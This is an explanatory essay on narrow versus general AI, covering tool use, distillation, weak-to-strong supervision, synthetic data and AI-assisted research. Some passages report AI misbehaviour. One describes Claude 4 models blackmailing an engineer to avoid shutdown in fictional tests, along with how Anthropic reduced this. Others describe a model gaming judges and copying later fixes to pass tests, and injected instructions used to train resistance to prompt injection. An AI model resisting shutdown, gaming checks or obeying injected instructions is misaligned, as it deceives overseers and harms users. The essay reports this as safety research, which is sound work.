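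Part of the appeal is safety. A translation service might need extensive knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, but its task ends with the translation. Developers could test each service before releasing it. They could also use AI to automate more and more of AI research without building a system that rewrites itself.

Language models are the most serious objection to this view. Drexler found it "difficult to imagine" what it could mean for a single system to generalise across the full range of human knowledge. He also expected little benefit from merging everyday work in fields such as organic chemistry and financial management. Within a few years, companies were training single models on nearly every subject and then specialising them with instructions or a little more training. Specialising a general model is usually cheaper than building each service from scratch, and a skill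 learned in one subject can help in another. Developers can also use training to merge specialist models into one.

Drexler could point out that many large models divide work among smaller networks inside them. In the translation system he describes, one component sends each fragment of a sentence to a few of several thousand small networks, which became specialised during training. Many language models now use a similar design. But these small networks are trained together and are of little use on their own, so nobody can test or sell them as separate services.

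Another objection is that some customers do want a general agent. A business owner may not know which services would make the business more profitable, and would pay for a system that works this out and acts on it with little supervision. Drexler's collection could include agents for limited tasks, but competition might push companies to remove the limits, as Gwern argued about tools. A collection that can develop almost any service could also develop a general agent, which it was supposed to make unnecessary. Drexler acknowledges this danger, and his proposal depends partly on people choosing not to build such agents.

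Today's agent systems resemble Drexler's proposal in that they use tools and can make new ones. *Harness^2* (2026) describes a recursive process for improving a harness, including its prompts, scripts and "skills", which are stored instructions for particular kinds of work. With the same Gemini model throughout, the average score on coding, web and office tasks rose from 72.4 to 80.8. Removing the skills reduced the score to 75.5, and removing the scripts reduced it to 77.1, so both helped. But Drexler expected generality to come from the collection of narrow systems, whereas in most current systems one general model directs the work, writes the code and often reviews the result.

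### The integration problem

Ben Goertzel thinks AGI does not yet exist partly because different kinds of AI are hard to combine. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 211* (2023), he argues that current kinds of language model, though useful, will never become human-level AGI by themselves. Chace's *Never work with children or animals … or humans* reports his view that developers cannot simply join different systems together. Since the late 1990s, Goertzel has worked on getting different systems to contribute to one large knowledge graph, a network of facts and their relationships. He admits that the mathematics is complicated and that the approach is hard to scale.

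Language models offer a cruder solution, which is to use text as a common format. A calculator, a search engine and Lean can all exchange text with a model even though nobody designed them to work together. This has worked surprisingly well, but text is a poor format for some things, such as the exact pressure of a robot's grip.

A common format also doesn't prevent errors from accumulating. Suppose a task has ten steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and one failure ruins the result. The task then succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95^10). If a checker catches four in five errors and the system fixes all of those, only 1% of steps still fail, and the task succeeds about 90% of the time (0.99^10).

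Longer tasks need a much better checker. Over 100 steps, the same checker raises the success rate from about 0.6% to 37%, and reaching 90% would require catching about 98% of errors. If only half of the fixes work, the success rate for ten steps is 74% instead of 90%. The calculation also treats errors as independent, which may be too optimistic when a model checks its own work, because it may miss the same mistake twice.

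Ordinary software tests seem to help less than the checker in this example. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that coding agents had roughly twice the odds of solving a task when they ran tests after their last edit. Doubling the odds would raise a 60% success rate to 75%. Even that may overstate the benefit of testing, because an agent whose work is going well may be more likely to reach a final test.

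Lean is far stricter, which helps explain how AI systems can produce enormous proofs. Suppose a proof needs 100,000 lines and a model gets 99.99% of lines right. The model would write an error-free proof only about once in 22,000 attempts. With Lean, it can find the faulty lines and keep replacing them until the proof passes.

Adding parts can also make a system worse. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with three harnesses on 198 difficult science questions. Each harness solved 8 to 13 questions that the model had missed when answering directly, but failed on 18 to 36 that the model had got right. The model alone solved 159 questions, while 175 were solved by at least one of the four set-ups. The harnesses therefore added useful abilities, but a system would have to choose the right set-up for each question to benefit from them.

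In another test, the Kimi K2.6 model made four attempts at each of 30 competition mathematics problems. Removing its tools raised the number of correct attempts from 104 to 116 out of 120, although the number of problems it solved at least once fell from 30 to 29. These models are weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may be better at deciding when not to use a tool.

### Where the generality lies

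Arnal and colleagues measured how much models depend on Lean when writing proofs. On 230 of their theorems, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 70.9% of the time with its tools and 2.6% when it had to write the whole proof in one attempt without them. The second condition also prevented revision, so they removed tools individually on a smaller set of 72 theorems. With all its tools, Sol proved 43 or 44. It still proved 44 without its library search tool, because it could look through the files directly. When it could revise but could not run Lean, it proved only 4.

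Sol needs Lean, but that doesn't mean Lean makes the system general. Lean suggests no ideas of its own, and it checks a given proof the same way whoever submits it. Changing the model while keeping the same tools makes a large difference. Astra proved 66 theorems that none of the other eight models could prove, and it failed on only one that any of them proved.

Results from software engineering also suggest that the model matters more than the details of the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports that one harness solved 49.0% of tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with Claude Opus 4. Changing the harness raised GPT-4o's score from 23.2% to 38.8%, but three harnesses for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 all scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. Better models may depend less on a carefully designed harness. However, all these agents could read files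 and run code, so the survey does not show that they could manage without tools.

Another way to locate a system's generality is to ask whether the rest of the system could replace a missing part. A language model can write a calculator, and Sol found another way to search when it lost its search tool, but a calculator could not replace a language model. By this standard, most of the generality in today's systems is in the model that directs the tools.

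Some narrow parts are much harder to replace. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) compared ways of controlling a robot arm on 60 simulated tasks, such as placing one object between two others. Galaxea 0.5, a network trained on thousands of demonstrations, succeeded on 53%. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded on 35% when it commanded each movement directly and 67% when it wrote code to control the arm. When Sol planned the task and Galaxea did the grasping, they succeeded on 85%. On a real arm, the pair succeeded in 29 of 45 attempts and Galaxea alone in 24, a difference that could be due to chance. The pair was also much slower, taking a median of 197 seconds compared with 38 for Galaxea alone.

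The two systems contributed different things. On the 30 hardest tasks, Galaxea alone succeeded on 13% and the pair on 77%, mainly because Sol was better at working out where objects should go. In Hickok's larger test of 916 tasks, the pair did almost as well with unfamiliar kinds of objects as with familiar ones, while the best purely learned systems lost at least 30 percentage points. But Sol's own code was much less reliable at picking things up, and it could not simply write a replacement for a skill Galaxea had learned through practice.

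## Can a narrower system teach a more general one?

When GPT-6.1 Sol worked with Galaxea, it used Galaxea's grasping skill but did not learn it. Developers can also train one AI system (the student) on the output of another (the teacher), so that the student keeps the skill and no longer needs the teacher. If this works when the teacher is the narrower system, a system that knows a great deal but learns poorly could help train an AGI.

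People learn most of what they know from others. A physicist who had to rediscover arithmetic and calculus alone would probably never reach an unsolved problem. A new AGI might similarly be able to learn anything but know almost nothing, and a language model could answer its questions on nearly every subject. Lenat wanted Cyc to learn by reading what people had written. An AGI learning from a language model could also ask for a better explanation.

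An AI system can surpass a narrower system that teaches it, but only if its training gives it the opportunity to combine what it is taught with other sources, reason about it and test its conclusions. It needs these opportunities because it cannot learn from its teacher what the teacher does not know. People learn from textbooks in much the same way, and can go on to solve problems that a textbook's author could not, even though the book itself cannot solve any.

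### Distillation

In distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each possible next word. Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives "Canberra" 80% and "Sydney" 20%, while the student gives each 50%. Training tries to reduce a number called the loss, which is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

L = Σ p(w) × ln(p(w) / q(w))

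Here p(w) is the teacher's probability for the word w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. In the example, the loss is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. It reaches zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical, so the student is penalised for giving Sydney anything other than a 20% chance, even if its own estimate is more accurate.

Developers often soften the probabilities first by dividing each model's raw scores by a "temperature" T before converting them into probabilities. This makes it easier for the student to learn from the teacher's less likely choices. With T = 2, a preference of 90% to 10% becomes 75% to 25%. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, who popularised distillation in 2015, also multiplied the loss by T², because softening weakens the training signal. The chip company Nvidia used this formula in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*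 (2026) to train a small component that guesses several words ahead of the main model.

A student that trains only on its teacher's text gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student therefore writes the answer and the teacher scores every word. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) defines the score as ln p(w) − ln q(w), where p(w) is the probability the teacher gives the word and q(w) is the probability the student gives it. If the student gave a word 50% and the teacher gives it 10%, the score is about −1.6, and training makes that word less likely. If the student gave it 20% and the teacher gives it 60%, the score is about +1.1, and training makes it more likely. The student gets feedback on every word, whereas a test of the final answer gives only one result for the whole attempt.

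The choice of method affects how general the student remains. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) compares training methods using specialist teachers with 8 billion adjustable values and a student with 1.7 billion. On one group of agent tasks, training on the teachers' text recovered 99.3% of their skill, compared with 73.3% for on-policy distillation. But it lowered the student's scores on unrelated tests by 14.8 points, while on-policy distillation lowered them by 3.3. A developer who wants another specialist might accept the larger loss, but one trying to build a generalist would not.

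### A recipe for synthetic data

Distillation in its strict form requires the teacher's probabilities. Anyone who can read a model's answers can also use them as synthetic data, which is training data written by AI. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* documents one such recipe for mathematics:

1. Nvidia's team collected problems with known answers and removed the easy ones, which left 95,164.
2. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote several solutions to each problem, some in words alone and some with the help of tools.
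3. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, compared each solution's final answer with the known one, and the team discarded solutions that were wrong.
4. This left 545,431 solutions, or nearly six per problem.

The team combined these solutions with proofs and with material on science, programming and general subjects. It trained a version of Nemotron on the mixture, then applied some reinforcement learning, mainly in the humanities and social sciences. The resulting model scored 92.5 on a set of Olympiad mathematics problems, up from 84.5 before this training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had written the solutions, scored 88.0 at its "high" effort setting. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stayed ahead on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions in many fields, by 34.5 to 32.1. On the four other tests, the two models scored within a point of each other, which Nvidia treats as a tie.

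The student model therefore matched the teacher model that had generated most of its training material, and outperformed it in one subject. The third step probably helped because it removed many of the teacher's mistakes before the student could learn them. The check was imperfect because a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

### From specialists to a generalist

Training a general model on the output of specialist models is now a common step in building language models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes an early version of this method. DeepSeek made copies of one pretrained model and gave each a large amount of reinforcement learning in a single field, such as mathematics, programming, logic or web search. These specialists then generated training data for the final model, which was at first only slightly worse than each specialist in that specialist's field. Further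 reinforcement learning on all the fields together eliminated this difference.

For its next model, DeepSeek replaced that last stage with on-policy distillation from more than ten specialists. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the loss as a weighted sum of the student's divergences from the specialists. In practice, a mathematics specialist scores the student's mathematics and a programming specialist scores its code.

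Training one model on everything from the start would be simpler, but improving one skill often makes another worse. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, calls this the "see-saw" effect. Losing other skills doesn't matter in a specialist model, because nobody will use the model outside its field.

In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) give scores for every specialist as well as for the generalist. They trained five specialists from the same general model, which can process text and pictures. They made a merged model by adding roughly a fifth of each specialist's parameter changes to the original, then improved it with a short period of on-policy distillation.

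| Model | Science and maths | Everyday pictures | Documents and charts | Finding items on a screen | Physical scenes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.3 | 58.2 | 71.8 | 51.3 | 51.0 | 58.1 |
| Science specialist | 72.9 | 62.0 | 77.5 | 15.9 | 51.5 | 56.0 |
| Picture specialist | 63.1 | 66.4 | 56.6 | 60.4 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Document specialist | 71.5 | 61.3 | 79.6 | 76.1 | 53.3 | 68.4 |
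| Screen specialist | 67.7 | 60.9 | 76.3 | 79.7 | 53.1 | 67.5 |
| Physical-scene specialist | 50.6 | 58.4 | 72.1 | 60.0 | 56.0 | 59.4 |
| Merged model | 67.5 | 62.3 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 54.3 | 67.6 |
| Final generalist | 71.0 | 64.9 | 77.8 | 78.3 | 57.1 | 69.8 |

The science specialist became much worse than the original model at finding items on a screen. The generalist, which learned from the specialists, gained most of the science specialist's skill without that weakness, and its average score was higher than any specialist's. But it beat all five specialists only on physical scenes, and only by about a point. Using the best specialist for each field would give an average of 70.9, slightly higher than the generalist's.

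These specialists were also much less narrow than a chess program. They all began as copies of a general model, and the document and screen specialists had trained on several fields before they specialised. Developers can clearly combine separately trained skills, but much of the generality was there before the specialists existed.

Larger models give similar results. The MiMo report compares Xiaomi's final model with its best teacher on 12 tests, and the final model did better on eight. On three of those eight, the best teacher was an earlier copy of the final model. On the seven tests with a separate teacher, the final model won five, always by less than two points. It clearly lost on a web-research test, scoring 45.4 against the teacher's 51.7.

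Nvidia's generalist beat its specialists on only two of 11 tests. One was Terminal Bench, which tests command-line work. The generalist scored 54.0, and the specialist that taught it this work scored 50.0. The generalist did especially well on the data-science tasks, and Nvidia's team suspects that what it learned from the office-work specialist helped. If so, it combined the skills of two specialists in a way that neither could alone.

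The same method barely worked on Humanity's Last Exam. The student's score rose from 25.6 to 26.7, while its teacher scored 32.1. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores only what the student writes, so it can't reinforce correct reasoning that the student never produces. Nvidia's team tried to fix this by first briefly training the student on examples from the teachers' own training data. This raised the student's final score on office work from 35.3 to 46.7, but its exam score only from 26.3 to 26.7.

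Developers can repeat the cycle by turning the improved generalist into a new set of specialists, and Nvidia repeated it once. The first round of distillation raised the average score on the 11 tests by 8.1 points, and the second raised it by 1.2. These results give no sign that the gains grow with repetition, but they are not a clean test of how far the cycle could go because the second round reused some of the earlier teachers.

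A high score does not guarantee that a specialist will teach well. *Train4Merge* (2026) compares teachers trained by reinforcement learning with teachers trained to imitate examples. The imitation-trained teachers scored higher on average, but their best student averaged 59.0%, while the best student of the reinforcement-trained teachers averaged 60.0%. A student may also fall well short of its teacher. In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), a teacher with 27 billion adjustable values had a higher average score than each of its four students in every group of tests.

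Students can also lose skills they have learned. When Nvidia trained its next model, Nemotron 3.5 Super, some skills peaked within a few steps and then declined as distillation continued. The team therefore ran the training in two stages. In the second stage, it dropped the specialists whose skills the student had already learned and used a frozen copy of the student to preserve those skills.

### Weak teachers and strong pupils

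The specialists were better than their pupil at the subjects they taught. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied the harder case, in which the teacher is worse than the pupil. They wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems much more capable than themselves, so they used a weak model in place of the people.

They first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, with some mistakes. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling for what it could achieve. Their measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

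(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 12 of a possible 20 points, for a score of 0.6. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as it would have if every label had been correct.

Students beat their teachers in nearly every experiment, but the margin varied widely. On 22 language tasks, a model from the GPT-4 family typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level teacher. On chess puzzles, students of the weakest teachers recovered almost nothing, but recovery could exceed 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. Students did worst at predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, usually recovering only about 10%.

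A student can do better than its labels because of what it learned in earlier training. Suppose the task is to decide whether film reviews are positive. A large language model can already distinguish positive reviews from negative ones, and the labels mainly indicate which question to answer. If the teacher's mistakes follow no simple pattern, the real distinction may be easier for the student to learn than the mistakes. Burns and colleagues found some support for this, since larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones. But when the gap between teacher and student was large, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student began to fit the errors.

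Two remedies helped, but neither worked everywhere. One rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The other, which helped in chess, used a chain of models in which each taught a slightly larger one.

Later research has clarified when weak teaching works. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that in an image-recognition test, the share of the performance gap recovered fell steadily as the teacher became weaker relative to the student. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student improves on its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. The assumptions are essential because a student that disagreed at random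 would do worse than its teacher.

The most impressive follow-up, *Trust Functions* (2026), describes a small network that uses the weak teacher's internal activity to predict whether each of the teacher's labels is correct. In tests of general knowledge, mathematics and chess, students trained only on the labels it predicted were correct did about as well as students trained on correct answers. Each student could then teach the next, with further gains. However, the small network had learned from a set of correct answers, so the students benefited from them indirectly.

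These experiments support only part of the claim that a narrow system could educate an AGI. A weak teacher can get a strong pupil to use abilities it already has, but those abilities have to come from another source. In the OpenAI experiments, they came from pretraining on a huge amount of human text. Burns and colleagues warn that this may have made the results look too good, because the text already contained many examples of people doing the tasks well. There will be no such examples for tasks that no person can do.

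### Judging answers and setting tasks

A teacher can also judge the pupil's own answers. In this method, called AI feedback, one model's judgement of an answer serves as the score in reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an influential example from 2022, had a model judge answers against a list of written principles, though only after an initial phase of training on human feedback.

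Checking is often easier than inventing, as with plans and proofs, so a weaker system can still be useful as a judge. *DeepSeek-V4* describes how DeepSeek used AI judgement for tasks that a program cannot check. The same model writes answers and marks them against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves it at both. This requires far fewer human ratings, though a model can overlook its own mistakes.

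Nvidia's team observed that as models become more capable, they more often get high scores from the judge without giving better answers, especially if the judge is a smaller model. In response, the team built a larger judge from Nemotron 3 Ultra itself. A narrow system that judges well at first could therefore become a bad judge as the model it trains improves.

Language models also write practice problems for training. DeepSeek needed many problems that were hard to solve but easy to check, so it built an AI agent to write them for DeepSeek-V3.2. For a subject such as travel planning, the agent collected information about hotels, restaurants and attractions, then wrote small programs to look it up. It proposed a simple task, along with a solution and a program to check answers, and corrected these until the solution passed the check. It then made the task harder in stages.

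One resulting task was to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating any city, hotel or restaurant, and with a meal budget that depended on the price of the second night's hotel. Finding a plan means searching a huge number of combinations, but a short program can check whether a plan obeys the rules. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model could solve at least once in 100 attempts, since a model learns nothing from a task it always fails. This left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 settings.

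Nvidia used smaller models to help train a larger one, Nemotron 3 Ultra, to ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents, such as an order to change a patient's record. The smaller Nemotron 3 Super wrote these instructions and revised them until Nemotron 3 Nano, which is smaller still, followed them. Nvidia then used the successful attacks to train a specialist teacher model for Ultra. Because a simple program checked whether the model had carried out the forbidden action, Super did not have to be more capable than the model it helped train.

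### How a pupil gets past its teacher

Suppose a teacher succeeds on 20% of its attempts at a certain kind of problem. A student that copies all the attempts will also succeed about 20% of the time. But if the teacher attempts a problem 16 times, the chance that at least one attempt is right is about 97% (1 − 0.8^16). A checker can pick out the correct solutions, and a student that trains only on those may succeed much more often than the teacher. Nvidia's team used this approach for difficult science problems, generating 16 solutions to each and using another model to mark them.

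The checker adds information the teacher lacked about which of its attempts were right. The checker can do this without being able to solve the problems itself. Lean could guide AlphaProof well beyond the human proofs it first imitated, because Lean can check a proof whether or not any teacher would have thought of it.

Developers can choose how closely a student must follow its teachers. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model that learned from 12 specialists, with no separate reward for correct answers. This made training simpler and cheaper, but the developers knowingly gave up the chance to surpass the specialists. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the opposite choice in Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, which was trained on the teacher's score plus α times a score for the outcome. The teacher's score discourages a shortcut to which the teacher assigns a very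 low probability, but a correct result can outweigh that if α is large enough.

The physical world can also serve as a checker. If a robot's teacher recommends a grip and the cup falls, the robot has evidence that the teacher was wrong. A scientist's experiment works the same way. Such tests can be slow and expensive, and the results are often harder to interpret than a dropped cup, but they don't require anyone to know the answer already.

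Several teachers can also correct one another without any checker. If three teachers each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, the majority answer will be right about 78% of the time. A student trained on the majority answers would therefore learn from more accurate answers than any single teacher could give. The gain is usually smaller in practice, because models trained on similar text tend to make similar mistakes.

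A model in training may also learn to pass the checks without learning the skill. When Nvidia trained a model specialized in software to repair faults in real programs, the project files could contain later versions in which people had already fixed the faults. The model could copy those fixes and pass every test. The team deleted the later history and blocked the commands that could download it again.

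### Model collapse and inherited faults

If AI systems learn from other AI systems for many generations, small errors could build up. Shumailov and colleagues described this danger, which they called model collapse, in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a language model on human text, trained a second on the first one's output, and continued in the same way. Unusual content disappeared first, and after several generations the models produced repetitive nonsense.

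Models trained on other models' writing lose rare facts partly by chance. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents, and a model writes 1,000 documents to train its successor. There is a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that none of them contains the fact, in which case the successor can't learn it. The loss is permanent if later generations are trained only on AI-written text.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that collapse depends on discarding the original data. They analysed a simple statistical model in which each generation learns from data produced by the one before. If the new data replace the old, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so after ten generations it is ten times as large. If developers keep all the earlier data and add the new, the error grows by a factor of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds about 1.64. Each new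 batch does less harm because it is a smaller part of the whole. Their experiments with small language models also showed no collapse when the data accumulated.

The reply is convincing when developers train on AI-written text deliberately, because no sensible developer would delete the human text. But it is hard to know how much AI-written text is already mixed in with the human text. DeepSeek noticed that some web pages it had collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) acknowledges that its base model may have learned from them indirectly. For DeepSeek-V4, the company filtered out mass-produced web pages, partly to reduce the risk of collapse. Models have kept improving while their developers used more synthetic data, so the risk of collapse looks manageable, at least when developers check the data and keep the original human text.

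A more ordinary problem is that the student can inherit the teacher's faults. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that a general model became better at mathematics and programming after training on a reasoning model's solutions, but its answers became much longer. Length is a minor fault and easy to notice. A teacher's errors about history or medicine could pass to the student just as easily, and a test of mathematics and programming would not reveal them.

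### Teaching values

AI-written lessons can also affect how a model behaves. In tests with fictional dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes did seriously harmful things, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct this, mostly through experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

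The team first had Claude write scenarios much like the tests, and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses that avoided the harmful action. The rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. The team then generated new responses using extra instructions that led the model to discuss its ethics and values, and removed those instructions before training. The rate fell to about 3%, although both sets of examples showed the same good behaviour.

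The best lessons looked quite different from the tests. In these, a user faces the ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. The team produced them in six steps:

1. It divided Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, into short sections.
2. It generated situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Claude wrote a first version of the user's message.
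4. Claude reviewed and improved that message.
5. Claude wrote a reply, with instructions to follow the constitution.
6. Claude reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the reply to fit it better.

About 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this advice reduced misconduct to around 1%. The team needed about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios for the same result. The model that learned from the advice also did better in a broader assessment of its behaviour, so it had probably learned more than how to pass the tests. The misconduct rate was 2% when the team left out the fourth step, a difference within the margin of error, and 19% when they left out the sixth.

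Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote these lessons and learned from them, so the teacher was no more capable than the pupil. But while writing them, it could refer to the constitution and revise its work. Training turned some of that careful work into the model's normal behaviour. People do something similar when they think hard about a decision once and then make it a habit. The method still relied on people to write the constitution, and a model could follow bad principles just as carefully.

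Anthropic also trained models on AI-written documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI systems behave well. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate in the test from 65% to 19%. The results come from older models in fictional situations, and nobody can be sure that the training would have the same effect on a much more capable model. Unwanted traits can also pass from one model to another through AI-written data, even when the text looks harmless.

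## How much do AI systems speed up AI research?

A narrow system that never becomes part of an AGI, and is never used to train one, can still bring AGI closer by helping people do research faster. Researchers' measurements of this help range from a slowdown to a twelvefold gain, and much of the spread comes from differences in what they measured. Coding is only part of research, so an engineer who finishes coding tasks in half the time does not produce twice as much research. Even if a company's researchers do produce twice as much, its models may not improve twice as fast, because research also depends on computing power.

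AI research was making rapid progress before AI could help much with it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's skill at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 each year.

### From the idea to the data centre

A project usually starts with an idea, such as a new way to clean training data. Language models can produce hundreds of plausible ideas, so the harder part is choosing which ones to spend scarce computing time on. In its April 2026 description of its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic said the speed-up was in "engineering execution rather than research judgment" (quoted by METR researcher Kwa, 2026).

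AI helps most with the next step, turning the idea into code. At the leading companies, models now write most of the code, with engineers directing and reviewing them. Faster coding also changes which ideas people try. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program.

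An experiment in AI usually means training a model and testing it. An AI agent can start the training run and fix it if it crashes, even overnight. It can speed up the computation only by improving the programs that run on the chips. Afterwards, an AI model can condense thousands of lines of logs into a page. A researcher still has to decide whether a small improvement is real and whether it will also appear in a model a hundred times larger.

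AI also improves the chips and data centres that all this work depends on. The best-known example is AlphaEvolve.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It searches for better programs, and it can work in any subject as long as somebody can write an automatic test that scores the results. Its limit is therefore checkability. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and provides the test. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

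1. It picks earlier programs from its database, favouring high scorers but including some unusual ones.
2. It shows them to Gemini models, which propose changes to the code.
3. It runs each changed program and scores it.
4. It stores the promising programs, so that later proposals can build on them.

The unusual programs are worth keeping because a mediocre one may contain an idea that works well when combined with another.

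One of AlphaEvolve's first tasks was to find a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory cannot take on more work, even if its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve tested its proposals on a simulation of past workloads and found a short rule that, Google DeepMind reported, recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power. It also achieved a 23% speed-up in a routine used to train Gemini, which cut total training time by only 1% because the routine took up about a twentieth of that time. In addition, it sped up FlashAttention, a widely used routine for language models, by as much as 32.5% and simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future Google chip.

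These percentages are modest, although 1% of the cost of training a leading model is a lot of money. They are also unusually solid evidence, since Google could measure them directly. But a second search of the same code would probably save less.

AlphaEvolve's mathematical results are more striking. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi et al., 2026) describes this as the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in 56 years. In November 2025, a team that included the mathematician Terence Tao reported trying AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known answer on most and improved on it in several.

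### ASI-Evolve and its store of knowledge

ASI-Evolve, which Xu and colleagues released in March 2026, applies a similar loop to AI research and adds two components. One is an "analyzer", a language model that reads the full output of each experiment and writes a short report for later rounds. The other is a store of human knowledge called a "cognition base". In each round, the system looks up a few relevant notes from this store and gives them to the model that designs the next experiment.

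ASI-Evolve's main task was to design a form of attention that needs less computation. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model relates each word to the others. In ordinary attention, doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. "Linear" designs only double it, but tend to be less accurate. The store held about 150 notes from 100 papers on such designs. Because every test took hours of training, one agent first checked each proposal for basic mistakes, and another repaired programs that crashed.

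Over 1,773 rounds, ASI-Evolve found 105 designs that beat DeltaNet, a good human design, in small models. The team trained five of these in larger models and tested them on 16 benchmarks. The best averaged 52.01, compared with 51.04 for DeltaNet and 51.38 for Mamba2, a more recent human design. The weakest of the five averaged 51.11, which is too close to DeltaNet's score to show a clear improvement. The new designs might also run more slowly than the human ones, because ASI-Evolve did not write the low-level code that makes a design fast on chips.

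Xu and colleagues found that the knowledge store made early progress much faster and did not restrict the search later on. In a standard puzzle, fitting 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible, ASI-Evolve matched the best known scores in 17 rounds. A rival, OpenEvolve, took 460 rounds to reach a slightly lower score, though it used different language models.

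As the search continued, the system's own experiments became more useful than its stored knowledge. Of all the designs, 51.7% came from stored knowledge, 38.2% from earlier experiments and 10.1% from neither. Among the 105 successful designs, the share from earlier experiments was higher, at 44.8%. By these figures, about 5.6% of the designs based on stored knowledge succeeded, compared with 6.9% of those based on earlier experiments and 3.9% of those based on neither.

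This is a direct case of a knowledge base helping AI research. Unlike Cyc, the store is tiny and contains ordinary notes with no formal logic. It works because a language model can read the notes and decide how to use them.

ASI-Evolve also designed rules for cleaning training data. Small models trained on the cleaned text averaged 44.13 on 18 tests, up from 40.17 with the original text. Four multiple-choice tests account for nearly 90% of that gain, and models trained on the original text had scored little better than guessing on all four. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. In a third task, the system invented training methods for reasoning. The best one raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on one set of competition problems from 67.5 to 80. All these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and many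 improvements that work in small models disappear in large ones.

### Why faster coding is not equally faster research

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, of which 40 are coding. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, it takes 4 hours, and the project takes 64. The whole project is then about 1.6 times faster. In general, if a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster, the overall speed-up is

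1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding takes 40 hours of a 100-hour project and becomes 10 times faster, the project takes 64 hours, a speed-up of 1.56 times. Even if coding took no time at all, the other work would still take 60 hours, so the speed-up could never exceed 1.67 times. Similarly, AlphaEvolve's faster routine cut Gemini's training time by only 1%, because the routine accounted for only part of that time.

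The calculation assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. But easier coding lets them run experiments they would have skipped, and some of those will be valuable, so the true gain could be greater than 1.6. It could also be smaller, because experiments need chips as well as code. Cunningham and colleagues list computing power for experiments among the possible bottlenecks, along with human labour and data. A researcher with ten times as many programs ready to run will mostly wait longer for chips unless the company buys more or the researcher gets better at choosing experiments.

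### Developers who were slower with AI

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each. They took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20%.

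This is one of the best-designed studies of the subject, and it shows how badly people can judge their own speed. It is much weaker evidence about AI research in late 2026, because the tools were from early 2025 and the developers knew their projects so well that AI had less to add. Kwa also reports that the ten developers who had tasks of both kinds wrote more code per task with AI, probably between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much, so developers can write more code while working more slowly.

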